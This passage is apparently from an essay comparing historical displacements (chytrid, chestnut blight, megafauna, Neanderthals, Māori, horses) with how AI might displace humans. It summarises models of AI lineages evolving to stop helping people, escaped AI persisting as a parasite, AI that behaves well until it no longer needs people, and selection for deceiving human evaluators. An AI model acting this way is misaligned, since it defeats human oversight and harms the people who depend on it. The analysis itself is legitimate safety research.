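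The fungus came from Asia, and the trade in live amphibians helped spread it. When it reached one amphibian community with no previous exposure, it infected more than 80 per cent of the species, according to *Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak* (2023). Amphibians have adaptive immune systems, but these seem to help little. *Amphibian infection tolerance to chytridiomycosis* (2023) attributes resistance mostly to defences that are always present, such as protective chemicals and microbes on the skin. These defences usually don't strengthen during an infection or leave lasting protection.

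Where some resistance exists, it can spread, and people can help. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* (2024) describes frog populations that recovered after people reintroduced resistant frogs, even though the fungus was still there. *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence* (2026) links survival alongside the fungus to skin defences that develop earlier in life.

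The American chestnut, once one of the most common trees in the forests of the eastern US, suffered a similar collapse. Around 1900 a fungus arrived on chestnut trees imported from East Asia, and by about 1950 the blight it caused had killed several billion trees. The fungus enters through cracks in the bark and kills a ring of tissue around the trunk, which starves everything above it. The roots often survive and send up new shoots, but the blight usually kills these before they flower.

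Millions of such shoots remain, so the species is not extinct, but its trees are far fewer and smaller than before, and it is no longer a major forest tree. Selection is unlikely to spread resistance because the trees hardly ever reproduce. European chestnuts have done better in many places because a virus infects and weakens the fungus. The same kind of virus has spread poorly in America, partly because the fungal strains there are more varied and it passes less easily between them.

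Rabbits, amphibians and American chestnuts all met a pathogen that was new to them. That helps to explain why each collapsed, while tapetis and Asian chestnuts live with the same pathogens. Other conditions help to explain why rabbits recovered and the others mostly did not:

| | Rabbits | Amphibians | American chestnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hosts for the pathogen | No reservoir species in Australia or Europe | Many species | Several trees, including some oaks |
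| Survival without a living host | Limited | Persists in the environment if moist | Grows on dead bark |
| Inherited resistance | Rare at first, then spread fast | Varies widely between species | Very little |
| Reproduction during the epidemic | Several litters a year | Slow in many of the worst-hit species | Almost none |

A pathogen with only one host usually spreads less easily as that host becomes rare, which gives the last survivors some protection. Reservoirs, meaning other hosts or places where the pathogen can persist, remove that protection. A frog species can dwindle to its last pond while the fungus lives on in a hardier species in the same water. The virulence trade-off also weakens, because the pathogen can kill all of one host and still persist elsewhere.

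### Applying this to people and AI

These diseases are relevant to whether humans will die out or decline in number. They are a poor guide to whether people will lose their jobs or their control over the future, because a virus can devastate a country without doing its work or making its laws.

Survival of the species is a low standard, even when the concern is extinction. If people suffered losses like those of Britain's rabbits, about 80 million of today's eight billion would be left, and humanity would still have survived. Inherited resistance would also develop too slowly for people to rely on it. The seven generations that took rabbits seven years at Lake Urana would take humans about two centuries.

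An artificial version of the immune system is more practical. People could use fast AI systems to find and remove harmful ones, as Boudry expects. But immune cells die with the body, apart from rare contagious cancers, so evolution has shaped them to protect it. A defensive AI system could keep running after its owner was gone, so its owners would need other ways to keep it working in their interest. It could also attack harmless software, much as the immune system attacks healthy tissue in an autoimmune disease.

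The virulence trade-off could restrain an escaped AI system that needed working computers and people to maintain them. A system that took a little computing power from each machine might last longer than one that crashed them, because owners would be slower to notice. But it could then become a lasting parasite on people. The restraint would also weaken if the system had a reservoir, such as unattended servers or machines that could maintain themselves.

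Pathogens do not plan ahead. The myxoma virus became milder because lethal strains spread less well, but it killed millions of rabbits first. An AI system that can plan might avoid destroying something it needed without first causing such losses. It might also behave well until it no longer needed people, which no pathogen of rabbits or frogs could do.

People can also plan, and they have eradicated smallpox, a fast-reproducing pathogen, without evolving. An intensified campaign began in 1967. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural infection came in 1977, less than half a human generation later. It helped that smallpox had no animal host and that one vaccine kept working. Influenza changes constantly and also infects birds and pigs, and nobody has come close to eradicating it.

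## Historical encounters between faster-changing and slower-changing groups

Humans have sometimes changed faster than other species, as when hunters reached continents full of large animals, and some human groups have changed faster than others. The same questions apply to each encounter: how much faster one side changed, what the two sides competed for, whether the faster side needed the slower one, and which kinds of displacement followed.

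### Large mammals and human hunters

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, counted 177 lost species of mammals weighing at least 10 kilograms. Some disappeared from more than one continent:

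| Region | Species lost | Severity | Earlier human species present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Moderate | Yes |
| Europe | 19 | Severe | Yes |
| Asia | 38 | Moderate in the south, severe in the north | Yes, in most of it |
| North America | 43 | Very severe | No |
| South America | 62 | Very severe | No |
| Australasia | 26 | Nearly total | No |

Researchers have long debated whether people or climate caused these losses. Svenning and colleagues point out that earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods were just as severe but did not kill large animals disproportionately. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years before they vanished. The losses also came at different times, about 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and mostly after 20,000 years ago in the Americas, which fits the spread of people better than any one change in climate. Sandom and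 colleagues found that the history of human settlement explained 64 per cent of the variation between regions, compared with 20 per cent for the best climate model.

Svenning worked on both studies, so they are not independent. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes a continuing debate and evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. Archaeologists have also found no kill sites in Australia, where the losses were worst. Still, the case that people were the main cause is strong.

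Human hunters could improve their spears, traps and use of fire within a lifetime, faster than their prey could respond. This advantage did not come from faster genetic evolution, since elephants and people both have generations of about 25 years. The hunters also did not depend on any one species. When mammoths became rare, hunters could live on deer and still kill the occasional mammoth, much as the frog fungus can persist in a hardier host.

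Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can push deaths above births. If deaths exceed births by 0.1 per cent of the herd each year, the herd shrinks by only 3 per cent in 30 years, which no hunter would notice, but after 5,000 years less than 1 per cent of it is left. In many places, the evidence fits a slow decline like this. South American kill sites span about 10,000 years, and Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that a rapid "blitzkrieg" explains all the losses.

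*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving species of large animals to estimate their past numbers and found that 91 per cent of them had also declined.

African animals may have done better because human hunters developed among them over a very long time, giving the animals a chance to adapt, though nobody knows what form this adaptation took. Another explanation is that early humans had already eliminated Africa's most vulnerable species. The continent lost its sabre-toothed cats and largest tortoises long before modern humans existed, though climate may have contributed. Diseases that evolved alongside people may also have kept human numbers down.

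Some people hope that a gradual introduction of AI will give society time to adapt. The survival of African elephants supports that hope if long exposure to humans made them warier or faster to breed. If long exposure only removed the vulnerable species earlier, it spread the losses over more time without preventing them.

### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' main expansion into Europe. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups exploited similar niches. They were therefore close to what ecologists call complete competitors, and in ecological theory even a small lasting advantage leads one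 complete competitor to exclude the other. It is not certain, however, that modern humans had such an advantage.

William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in 2016 in which culture gives one population an advantage over another. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) explains that a small group with more developed culture could push out a larger one, even if neither was more intelligent. The model extends the Lotka–Volterra equations by letting each population's level of culture change along with its size. Better tools and skills support more people, and more people can maintain and improve more skills. As *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains, this feedback can produce two stable states: a small population with little culture and a large one with much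 more. Newcomers who reach the higher state can exclude natives who remain in the lower one.

Faster cultural change does not necessarily help the newcomers in this model. Exclusion is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes. This is probably because a small group has too few people to maintain its skills, and slower cultural change gives it more time to grow before it loses them and the advantage they provide.

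Feldman also worked on a model in which modern humans need no advantage at all. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, treat each population as a set of small bands and repeat these steps:

1. One band, chosen at random, dies out.
2. A copy of another randomly chosen band from the same region takes its place, whichever species it belongs to.
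3. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and competes for the empty place on equal terms.

Chance makes the number of Neanderthal bands rise and fall. If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace Neanderthals eventually, because more modern humans can arrive if those in Europe disappear, but Neanderthals can't return once they are gone. If both species migrate at the same rate per band, the larger population is more likely to replace the smaller one. Its odds of doing so are roughly the square of the ratio of population sizes, so a population three times as large succeeds about nine times out of ten.

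Replacement by chance takes time. Kolodny and Feldman find that if Europe supported 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model is consistent with 12,000 years of coexistence between Neanderthals and modern humans, as long as each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years.

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) reply in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* that chance is too slow to explain the replacement. They model 100 bands in a single line, with Neanderthals at one end and modern humans at the other, so that the two species compete only where they meet. If chance alone decided those contests, replacement would finish within 10,000 years only if bands lasted no more than four years on average. If modern humans won 55 per cent of contests, bands could last a more plausible 20 years. They also suspect that one-way migration conceals an advantage,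 since something must explain why one species could enter the other's territory but not the reverse.

Much of the disagreement over timing comes from geography. In a version of Kolodny and Feldman's model that arranges bands in a chain, if Europe holds 100 bands, each territory typically changes hands 28 times during replacement, or about once every 430 years over 12,000 years. If it holds 500 bands, each territory changes hands 694 times, or about once every 17 years. Nobody knows the real number of bands or how far they moved, so these calculations cannot rule out chance. But Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans also replaced the Denisovans and archaic Africans. If each outcome were equally likely to go either way, modern humans would replace all three groups only one time in eight.

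Other explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance do not require modern humans to have been better competitors either. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) finds that the Neanderthals' small numbers might have been enough to cause their extinction, through inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that repeated interbreeding with a larger population could have absorbed them over 10,000 to 30,000 years. People with ancestry from outside Africa have inherited a small share of their DNA from Neanderthals.

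There is also little direct evidence that modern humans adapted faster before they replaced Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman note that archaeologists cannot tell the two groups' tools apart in the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region where the groups first met. Art and complex tools became much more common in Europe around the time of the replacement, but contact with new places and people may have caused that change. The Neanderthals' extinction is therefore a poor example of a faster-adapting group replacing a slower one.

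The most relevant part of Kolodny and Feldman's model for AI may be that only one side can recover from a total loss. If people removed every escaped copy of an AI system, someone could release another, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Repeated attempts would therefore be dangerous even if each had little chance of success and the systems adapted no faster than their opponents.

### Foragers and farmers in Europe

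Farmers from Anatolia and the Aegean began spreading into Europe about 8,600 years ago, and over several thousand years farming replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread into central Europe and compared the results with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people. They estimate that farmers had about five times the foragers' effective population size, a genetic measure related to the number of people who have children. This advantage in numbers does not show that farmers improved their way of life faster, and in many places early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers.

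Farmers and foragers competed only weakly along much of the route. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate an overlap coefficient of about 0.2. Farmers wanted fertile soil, while foragers could use forests, rivers and coasts. The two groups coexisted for many generations, and in some places for thousands of years.

With an overlap of 0.2, the competition equations predict that a population can survive if its rival's carrying capacity is less than five times its own. If effective population size is a fair guide to carrying capacity, the foragers were almost exactly at that threshold, where a population would decline very slowly. This match is weak evidence, because the ratio could be anywhere from three to seven and the overlap anywhere from 0.15 to 0.33. The foragers also disappear eventually in the simulations.

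Foraging disappeared as a way of life, but foragers left descendants among the farmers. In the best-fitting simulations, the two groups mixed more and more in each place over roughly 70 generations, though that figure is very uncertain. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, European farmers of this period typically had about 20 per cent forager ancestry, and the share rose as farming communities absorbed their neighbours. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* found an average of 35 per cent at four later sites.

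A forager could learn to farm or marry into a village, and any children would belong to the growing farming population. People who lose work to AI can learn to use it, but they cannot join the AI population or have children who belong to it. The closest equivalent would be the merger of people and AI that Rainey and Hochberg describe.

### Māori and British settlers in New Zealand

European colonial expansion brought together groups with much larger differences in technology. In New Zealand, a well-documented case, about 100,000 Māori lived on the islands when James Cook arrived in 1769. Their ancestors had been the faster-changing group in an earlier encounter, when they hunted the moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within a few generations of settling there.

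| Year | Māori | Settlers |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | About 80,000 | About 2,000 |
| 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 |
| 1896 | 42,000 | About 700,000 |

Introduced diseases such as influenza, measles and tuberculosis caused much of the decline in Māori numbers. Wars between Māori groups armed with European muskets also killed perhaps 20,000 people before 1840. Meanwhile, the settler population doubled about every seven years, at first mainly through immigration.

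Māori adapted quickly to European trade and warfare. By the 1850s they were growing wheat, running flour mills and ships, and supplying much of Auckland's food. They also redesigned their forts with trenches and bunkers that protected defenders from artillery. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders survived a heavy bombardment and drove back an assault by a much larger British force. But by then Britain had more than 10,000 soldiers in the colony and could replace its losses more easily than Māori could.

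The settlers mainly wanted land. At first they also needed Māori for food, labour and protection, which gave them a reason to keep the peace. They depended on Māori less as the settler population grew. In July 1863, British troops invaded the Waikato, a prosperous Māori farming district in the North Island. The government later confiscated much of it. Māori lost even more land through sales, many of them after a new court divided shared ownership into individual titles that were easier to buy. Today about 5 per cent of the country is Māori land.

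This history is relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose political influence when powerful institutions no longer need them. Māori leaders secured written guarantees in the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, when Māori outnumbered settlers by about 40 to 1. The treaty did not stop the land losses, and in 1877 a judge called it "a simple nullity". But Māori kept invoking it, and in 1975 Parliament created a tribunal to hear their claims. Governments have since returned some land and paid compensation.

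The Treaty of Waitangi, an early agreement between Māori and the British Crown, was worth having, but it gave Māori little protection while the stronger side could ignore it. It regained force partly because Māori could vote and protest, and partly because many other New Zealanders came to think Māori claims were just. The Māori population has recovered, and nearly 900,000 people now identify as Māori, but they have not regained the control over the country that Māori had in 1840.

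### Living apart and being useful

The Amish have kept a slower way of life inside one of the world's fastest-changing economies. They travel by horse and buggy, and their communities decide which new technologies to accept. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their North American population at 421,200, up 32 per cent since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of them join the church as adults, so each couple raises more than four future members on average.

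The success of the Amish depends partly on the society around them. They sell to outsiders, use modern hospitals and rely on the courts to protect their property. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The majority loses little by allowing such exceptions for a group that makes up about one in 900 North Americans. But the Amish still compete with outsiders for farmland, and Elizabethtown College lists affordable land among the reasons the Amish start new settlements.

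The Amish have avoided all four kinds of displacement within their own communities, although they have little influence over the country's future. People who wanted to live without AI might manage something similar if governments protected their land and their right to refuse it, but their future would still depend on what everybody else did about AI.

Domestic animals, by contrast, have survived because people want their meat, milk, wool or labour. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. Domestic animals have succeeded in numbers without gaining any control over their lives. A chicken bred for meat usually lives for only about six weeks. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to a domestic animal, but people could end up in that position, as Butler expected.

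### Horses after the engine

Usefulness protects an animal only as long as it lasts. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives these counts for American farms:

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

From 1920 to 1954, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). A tractor did more work in a day than horses did, and in a 1943 study of farms in the South it cut the cost of some operations by up to half. Horses may have kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that did not guarantee their work would pay for their feed.

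*Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper report, dates the fall in horse numbers from 1915, but mules increased until 1925. Mules worked mainly in the South, where many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to justify buying a tractor. This niche delayed their decline for about ten years, until tractors improved and small farms merged.

Farmers reduced their herds of horses and mules partly by breeding fewer replacements and partly by selling animals for slaughter. From 1948 to 1958, about 40 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to animal food plants, which mostly supplied dogs and cats. Horses lost their economic role first, and their numbers then fell because their owners controlled whether they lived and bred. They did not go extinct, since people still liked to ride them. Stable Management reports about 3.6 million horses and ponies in the 2012 agricultural census.

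Unlike horses, people can own land and machines, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children. The comparison becomes more worrying if people lose those rights along with their jobs, because their survival would then depend on whether someone else wanted to keep them.

### Separating speed from other advantages

In most of these encounters, the side that changed faster had other advantages too:

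| Encounter | Main advantages of the winning or larger side | Did it need the other side? | Outcome for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters and large mammals | Learned hunting methods, alternative prey | Not any one species | Many extinctions |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Disputed: culture, numbers or chance | No | Extinction, with some interbreeding |
| Farmers and foragers | Numbers | Not generally | Loss of a way of life, with much mixing |
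| Settlers and Māori | Numbers, weapons, disease | At first | Decline and recovery in numbers, lasting loss of control |
| Modern society and the Amish | Numbers, wealth, technology | No | Growth |
| People and cattle | Control of breeding | Yes | Growth without control |
| Engines and horses | Cheaper work | No | Loss of role, then numbers |

European expansion comes closest to a natural experiment, because Europeans took similar ships and guns to places where disease had very different effects. In central Mexico, smallpox arrived in 1520, while the Spanish and their many Indigenous allies were still fighting the Aztec empire. The region had an estimated 5 million to 25 million people before the conquest, but only about one or two million Indigenous people remained by the early 1600s. In West Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed the newcomers. During the early nineteenth century, nearly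 half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year.

Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914, after quinine had made malaria less deadly and machine guns had increased their military advantage. Africans remained the large majority almost everywhere. In India around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons ruled nearly 300 million people, whose taxes, labour and military service they needed. Societies with weaker technology often lost control, but whether their populations collapsed depended much more on disease and settlement than on the technological gap.

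Some countries kept control by catching up. Japan built a modern army and navy after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it defeated Russia in 1905. Ethiopia used imported rifles to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. Both could buy or learn what their opponents had. People can also use AI to defend themselves against AI, but unlike a rifle, an AI might not follow its users' instructions.

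### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted, can make slower-changing groups look safer than they were. The Amish are still here to study, but many other communities that tried to live apart dissolved, and the Shakers have almost disappeared. Similarly, cattle are a success among domesticated animals, but people never domesticated most large mammal species, and many of those are extinct.

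Bias can also make the faster-changing group look stronger, because historians have more to write about when newcomers conquer a place than when they arrive, fail and leave few traces. Amadei and colleagues note that groups of modern humans reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago but left no surviving lineages, while Neanderthals lived on in the region for tens of thousands of years. A comparison that begins with the later, successful migration leaves out those failures.

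The outcome can also influence which side people describe as faster. Nobody measured how quickly Neanderthals and modern humans were improving before they met, so people may infer that the winner was faster because it won. Kolodny and Feldman show that even a replacement driven by chance often looks like steady progress in hindsight, especially near the end, when the losing side is almost gone. Everyone alive today also descends from people who survived every earlier encounter, so we would see an unbroken record of human survival however close humanity had come to extinction.

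## Mathematical models of human and AI populations

People have never shared the world with a population that they build and repair themselves, so there is no direct precedent for how this might end. Several researchers have now built models of the kind Cowen asked for, in which they can change one condition at a time, such as the speed of AI generations or AI's ability to manage without people, and work out what follows. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

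### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao published the most detailed model in November 2026. They ask when natural selection among AI lineages would favour helping people, given that helping uses resources a lineage could spend on making more copies of itself. The model works as follows:

1. A copy is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one standard model. In each AI generation, every copy either helps people or serves itself. Each lineage passes on *f*, the share of its copies that help.
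2. In a normal generation, a self-serving copy leaves *m* copies. A helpful copy leaves fewer, because helping costs it a fraction *c* of its resources.
3. With probability *p*, a shared failure hits every copy in the lineage at once. It might be a fault in the model's weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. A copy then leaves descendants only if someone restores it.
4. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s*, their targeting accuracy, and a self-serving copy with probability 1 − *s*.
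5. The lineage may also be able to restore its own copies, whether or not they helped anyone. The capacity ratio, *h*, compares this ability with people's.

Selection favours the lineage with the highest average growth over many generations. Suppose that people never restore the wrong copy and that the AI cannot restore itself. A lineage in which no copy helps grows fastest until the first shared failure, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every copy helps comes through failures well but pays for it in every normal generation. Long-run growth depends on *f* through

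*p* ln(*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*)

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 5 per cent, selection favours lineages in which 40 per cent of copies help. Such a lineage grows about 1.2 per cent more per generation than one in which every copy helps. Helping is a kind of insurance, and a lineage buys only as much as the risk justifies.

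Mistakes by people and backups owned by the AI both make the insurance less valuable. The full formula, when people offer only restoration, is

favoured share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

with zero and one as the limits. The middle term accounts for the self-serving copies that people restore by mistake, and the last term for the copies that the lineage restores by itself. With perfect targeting, the example gives:

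| Capacity ratio, *h* | Favoured share of helpful copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.302 |
| 0.2 | 0.204 |
| 0.41 or more | 0 |

So AI can stop helping people long before it can restore itself as well as people can. Accurate targeting matters as much. If the AI has no backups of its own but people choose correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the favoured share falls from 0.40 to 0.28, and it is zero when accuracy is below about 78 per cent. Targeting plays the same role here as the separate treatment of each symbiont in Frean and Abraham's model.

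The insurance also works only if copies of the same lineage behave differently from one another, and copies that share the same weights may well act alike. Lo and Zhao examine the case in which all of a lineage's copies act alike in each generation. Selection then favours either complete help or none. In the example, it favours none once the capacity ratio exceeds about 0.09, so a ratio of 0.1 gives no help, whereas independent copies would give 0.302.

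Besides repairing AI, people also pay for it in normal times. If helpful copies earn enough extra to replace the resources they use to help, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. In the example, a payment worth 5 per cent of a copy's normal resources would be enough if it were perfectly targeted at helpful copies. A model that includes payment is probably closer to the present situation than one with restoration alone, since customers already pay for useful products. But the products they find useful may harm other people.

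### How much help people need

Selection can favour some help without favouring enough. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth in each generation by

human growth = *g* + *E*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

Here *g* is growth without AI, *b* is the benefit from helpful activity and *d* is the harm from self-serving activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of copies per person. If exposure can rise without limit, people need at least *d*/(*b* + *d*) of AI activity to be helpful. For example, if *b* is 0.07 and *d* is 0.03, the minimum helpful share is 0.30.

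With a capacity ratio of 0.1, selection favours a share of 0.302, and people and AI can coexist. With a ratio of 0.2, it favours 0.204, and people die out if the AI population can also outgrow them without their help. The two cases differ by a modest improvement in AI's ability to repair itself, and AI evolves equally fast in both.

The result depends heavily on what happens at high exposure. Suppose the human population would grow by 5 per cent per generation without AI. People would need a helpful share of 0.25 if exposure could never rise above 10, but only 0.05 if it could never rise above 2, in which case a share of 0.204 would be more than enough. Laws that kept AI out of farming, water supply and medicine might limit exposure, but the model does not cover how to achieve such a limit.

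The model also does not specify how self-serving AI harms people. It assigns the same harm to every copy that spends its resources on replication, even if people do not need those resources. Its extinction result therefore follows partly from an assumption about harm that it does not test. Another assumption is that the human population would grow without AI, which is already untrue of many countries with low birth rates.

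Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges to check how often selection would favour enough help. It did so in 2.4 per cent of the combinations with restoration only and no self-repair, and in 36.4 per cent when people also gave rewards worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal resources. Because the ranges are guesses, neither figure is a probability that humanity will survive. The comparison suggests that rewarding help in normal times is a stronger incentive than offering to restore helpful systems after a rare disaster.

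### Where speed enters

Neither the share of help that selection favours nor the share people need depends on the generation ratio. In the coexistence result, that ratio appears only in the condition that the AI population can outgrow people without their help:

*M*[*p* ln(*h*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*)] > *g*

*M* is the generation ratio, and the bracketed term is the AI population's unaided growth per AI generation. The formula applies when people would restore one copy for each one they repair, so *h* is also the number of copies a lineage can restore by itself for each one it had.

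Suppose that *h* is 0.2, failures again occur in 2 per cent of generations, and the human population would grow by about 10 per cent per generation. The ratio matters only within a narrow range:

| Copies left by each self-serving copy in a normal generation | Generation ratio at which AI outgrows people unaided |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | None, because the AI population shrinks |
| 1.035 | 66 or more |
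| 1.5 | 1 or more |

Lo and Zhao estimate that the present ratio is between 25 and 120, which could be above or below the middle case. But if AI copies increase by half in each generation, a ratio of one is enough for them to displace humans, and a higher ratio only makes this happen sooner. If the copies cannot sustain themselves, extra generations do not help them.

Speed also affects how long selection takes to change AI's behaviour. Most of the results leave this out because they assume that the favoured lineage has already taken over. In the example with no self-repair, suppose that nearly all lineages help all the time and that the favoured lineage, with its 40 per cent share, starts out a hundredth as large. It would need at least 380 AI generations on average to catch up, or 190 years at two generations a year.

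Simulations by Lo and Zhao give similarly long delays. They started with AI populations that people had selected for helpfulness, then removed the controls and let selection continue, with 50 AI generations to each human one. The average helpful share stayed at 0.87 or higher in all three cases during the first human generation. Selection favoured long-run shares of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, which populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach. The population heading for 0.20 would eventually fall below the one third that people needed, but it would have looked safe for a person's whole lifetime.

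Helpfulness can disappear much sooner if people stop targeting restoration. If helping reduces fitness by 5 per cent, always-helpful lineages then shrink relative to self-serving ones in every normal generation. Over one human generation, their relative size falls to about 28 per cent of its starting value with a ratio of 25, 8 per cent with a ratio of 50, and 0.2 per cent with a ratio of 120. Learning or deliberate search could speed up the change further, as in the companion model by the same two researchers.

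More AI generations can also help people. Each generation brings some chance that AI systems will fail, and people who can work without AI do better when that happens. Frequent failures give people a reason to keep their own skills, which they also need to control AI. In one example, selection among people preserves enough independence for effective control if there are at least 13 AI generations per human generation and each has a 1 per cent chance of a failure. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, at least 64 are needed. Very reliable AI could weaken human control because people would seldom need to practise working without it.

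The model holds targeting accuracy fixed. This probably understates the importance of speed, because accuracy could fall if AI systems got better at appearing helpful faster than people got better at checking them.

### Why full dependence prevents extinction

In this model, an AI population with no ability to restore itself cannot drive people extinct, even if it does them serious harm. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer AI systems. The next shared failures reduce the AI population, which lowers exposure and lets the human population grow again. If people lost all ability to restore AI, the next failure would eliminate it.

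In a simulation of this case, the favoured helpful share was 0.20, but people needed 0.32. The human population declined as AI spread, then recovered after AI collapsed. Once people were numerous, AI began to grow again. The proof rules out a permanent slide to zero, but not a deep crash. A population in the model can shrink to a tiny fraction and still recover, whereas the last few real people in such a case may be unable to find one another or feed themselves.

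Butler also expected machines' dependence on people to save people from extinction but not from loss of control. In this model, that dependence protects people because the machines die when their repairers do, not because the machines are kind.

### How people could lose that protection

The protection ends if AI becomes able to restore itself well enough to keep growing without people, and selection can favour this change. In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages spend resources either on helping people or on their own backups. If backups provide more restoration than people do for the same resources, selection favours lineages that spend nothing on people. The share spent on helping people then drops from its full value to zero in one step, so people watching that share would get no gradual warning. They would learn more by tracking the resources AI needs for its own backups.

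Growth in AI numbers can have a similar effect, even without technical advances, by diluting the help people can give each copy. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and AI's capacity to restore itself is initially a tenth of what people can offer each copy. If the AI population doubles, people can offer each copy half as much, so the ratio rises to 0.2 and the favoured helpful share falls from 0.302 to 0.204. The share reaches zero when the population is about four times its original size. Dilution does not occur if one repair serves every copy, as when engineers fix a fault in shared weights.

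People may also stop targeting because of free riding. Somebody has to check which systems help and refuse to restore the others, but people who do none of this work benefit too. If everyone shares the benefits equally and only the checkers do the work, selection removes the checkers. If checkers get some private benefit, the habit can sustain itself, but only once enough people have adopted it to change how AI behaves.

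This change would be extremely slow if it happened through human genes. If checking reduced population growth by 1 per cent per generation, checkers would take about 220 generations, or roughly 6,000 years, to fall from 90 per cent of humanity to half. Habits and business practices can change within a few years, so free riding is a more plausible problem for companies than for inherited behaviour. Governments can solve such problems by paying inspectors from taxes or making tests compulsory, but the model includes neither option.

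Dilution and free riding remove the incentive to help people, but in the proofs they lead to human extinction only when AI can outgrow people without human help. In the model, humans go extinct only if AI has some ability to repair itself.

When AI has that capacity, chance can decide the outcome. If a larger human population can restore more systems, human growth encourages AI to help, which supports further growth. Likewise, human decline discourages help, which leads to further decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point in which people initially received too little help. In 52 per cent of them, help rose above the required level within ten human generations. In one run, five shared failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and people flourished. In another, only one occurred in that generation, and people declined towards zero. Relative pace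 mattered a great deal in these runs because people had to become numerous before AI did.

### AI systems that design their successors

The lineages in that model inherit a fixed tendency to help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead considers programs that write their own successors, which may be very different from the programs that wrote them. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. The model has no human population, so it cannot show whether people would die out, but it helps show what kind of AI they would be dealing with.

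Selection never lowers average fitness if offspring are exact copies of their parents, according to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Self-designing programs do not meet that condition. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. There are no better programs to select, so fitness falls in every generation.

A program's long-run success depends on the growth of its whole line of descent, so a program that is excellent at everything except designing successors will soon be irrelevant. Suppose that one program has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has 4 copies and the second has 1,024.

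Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and programs can be locked. Locking means that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Once a good design appears, its locked line cannot deteriorate, so it eventually outgrows all less fit programs. A company that keeps its best model in service while experimenting with new ones has a similar safeguard. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that it swamps all the older locked lines, even if many of its own offspring are useless. Poor programs can then keep reappearing in large numbers.

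High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris models fitness as the sum of real capability and successful deception of human evaluators. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a population can approach the maximum of 13 only by becoming as capable and as deceptive as possible. This assumes that the two traits evolve independently. The result would be different if deception made a program less capable, or if evaluators punished it often enough.

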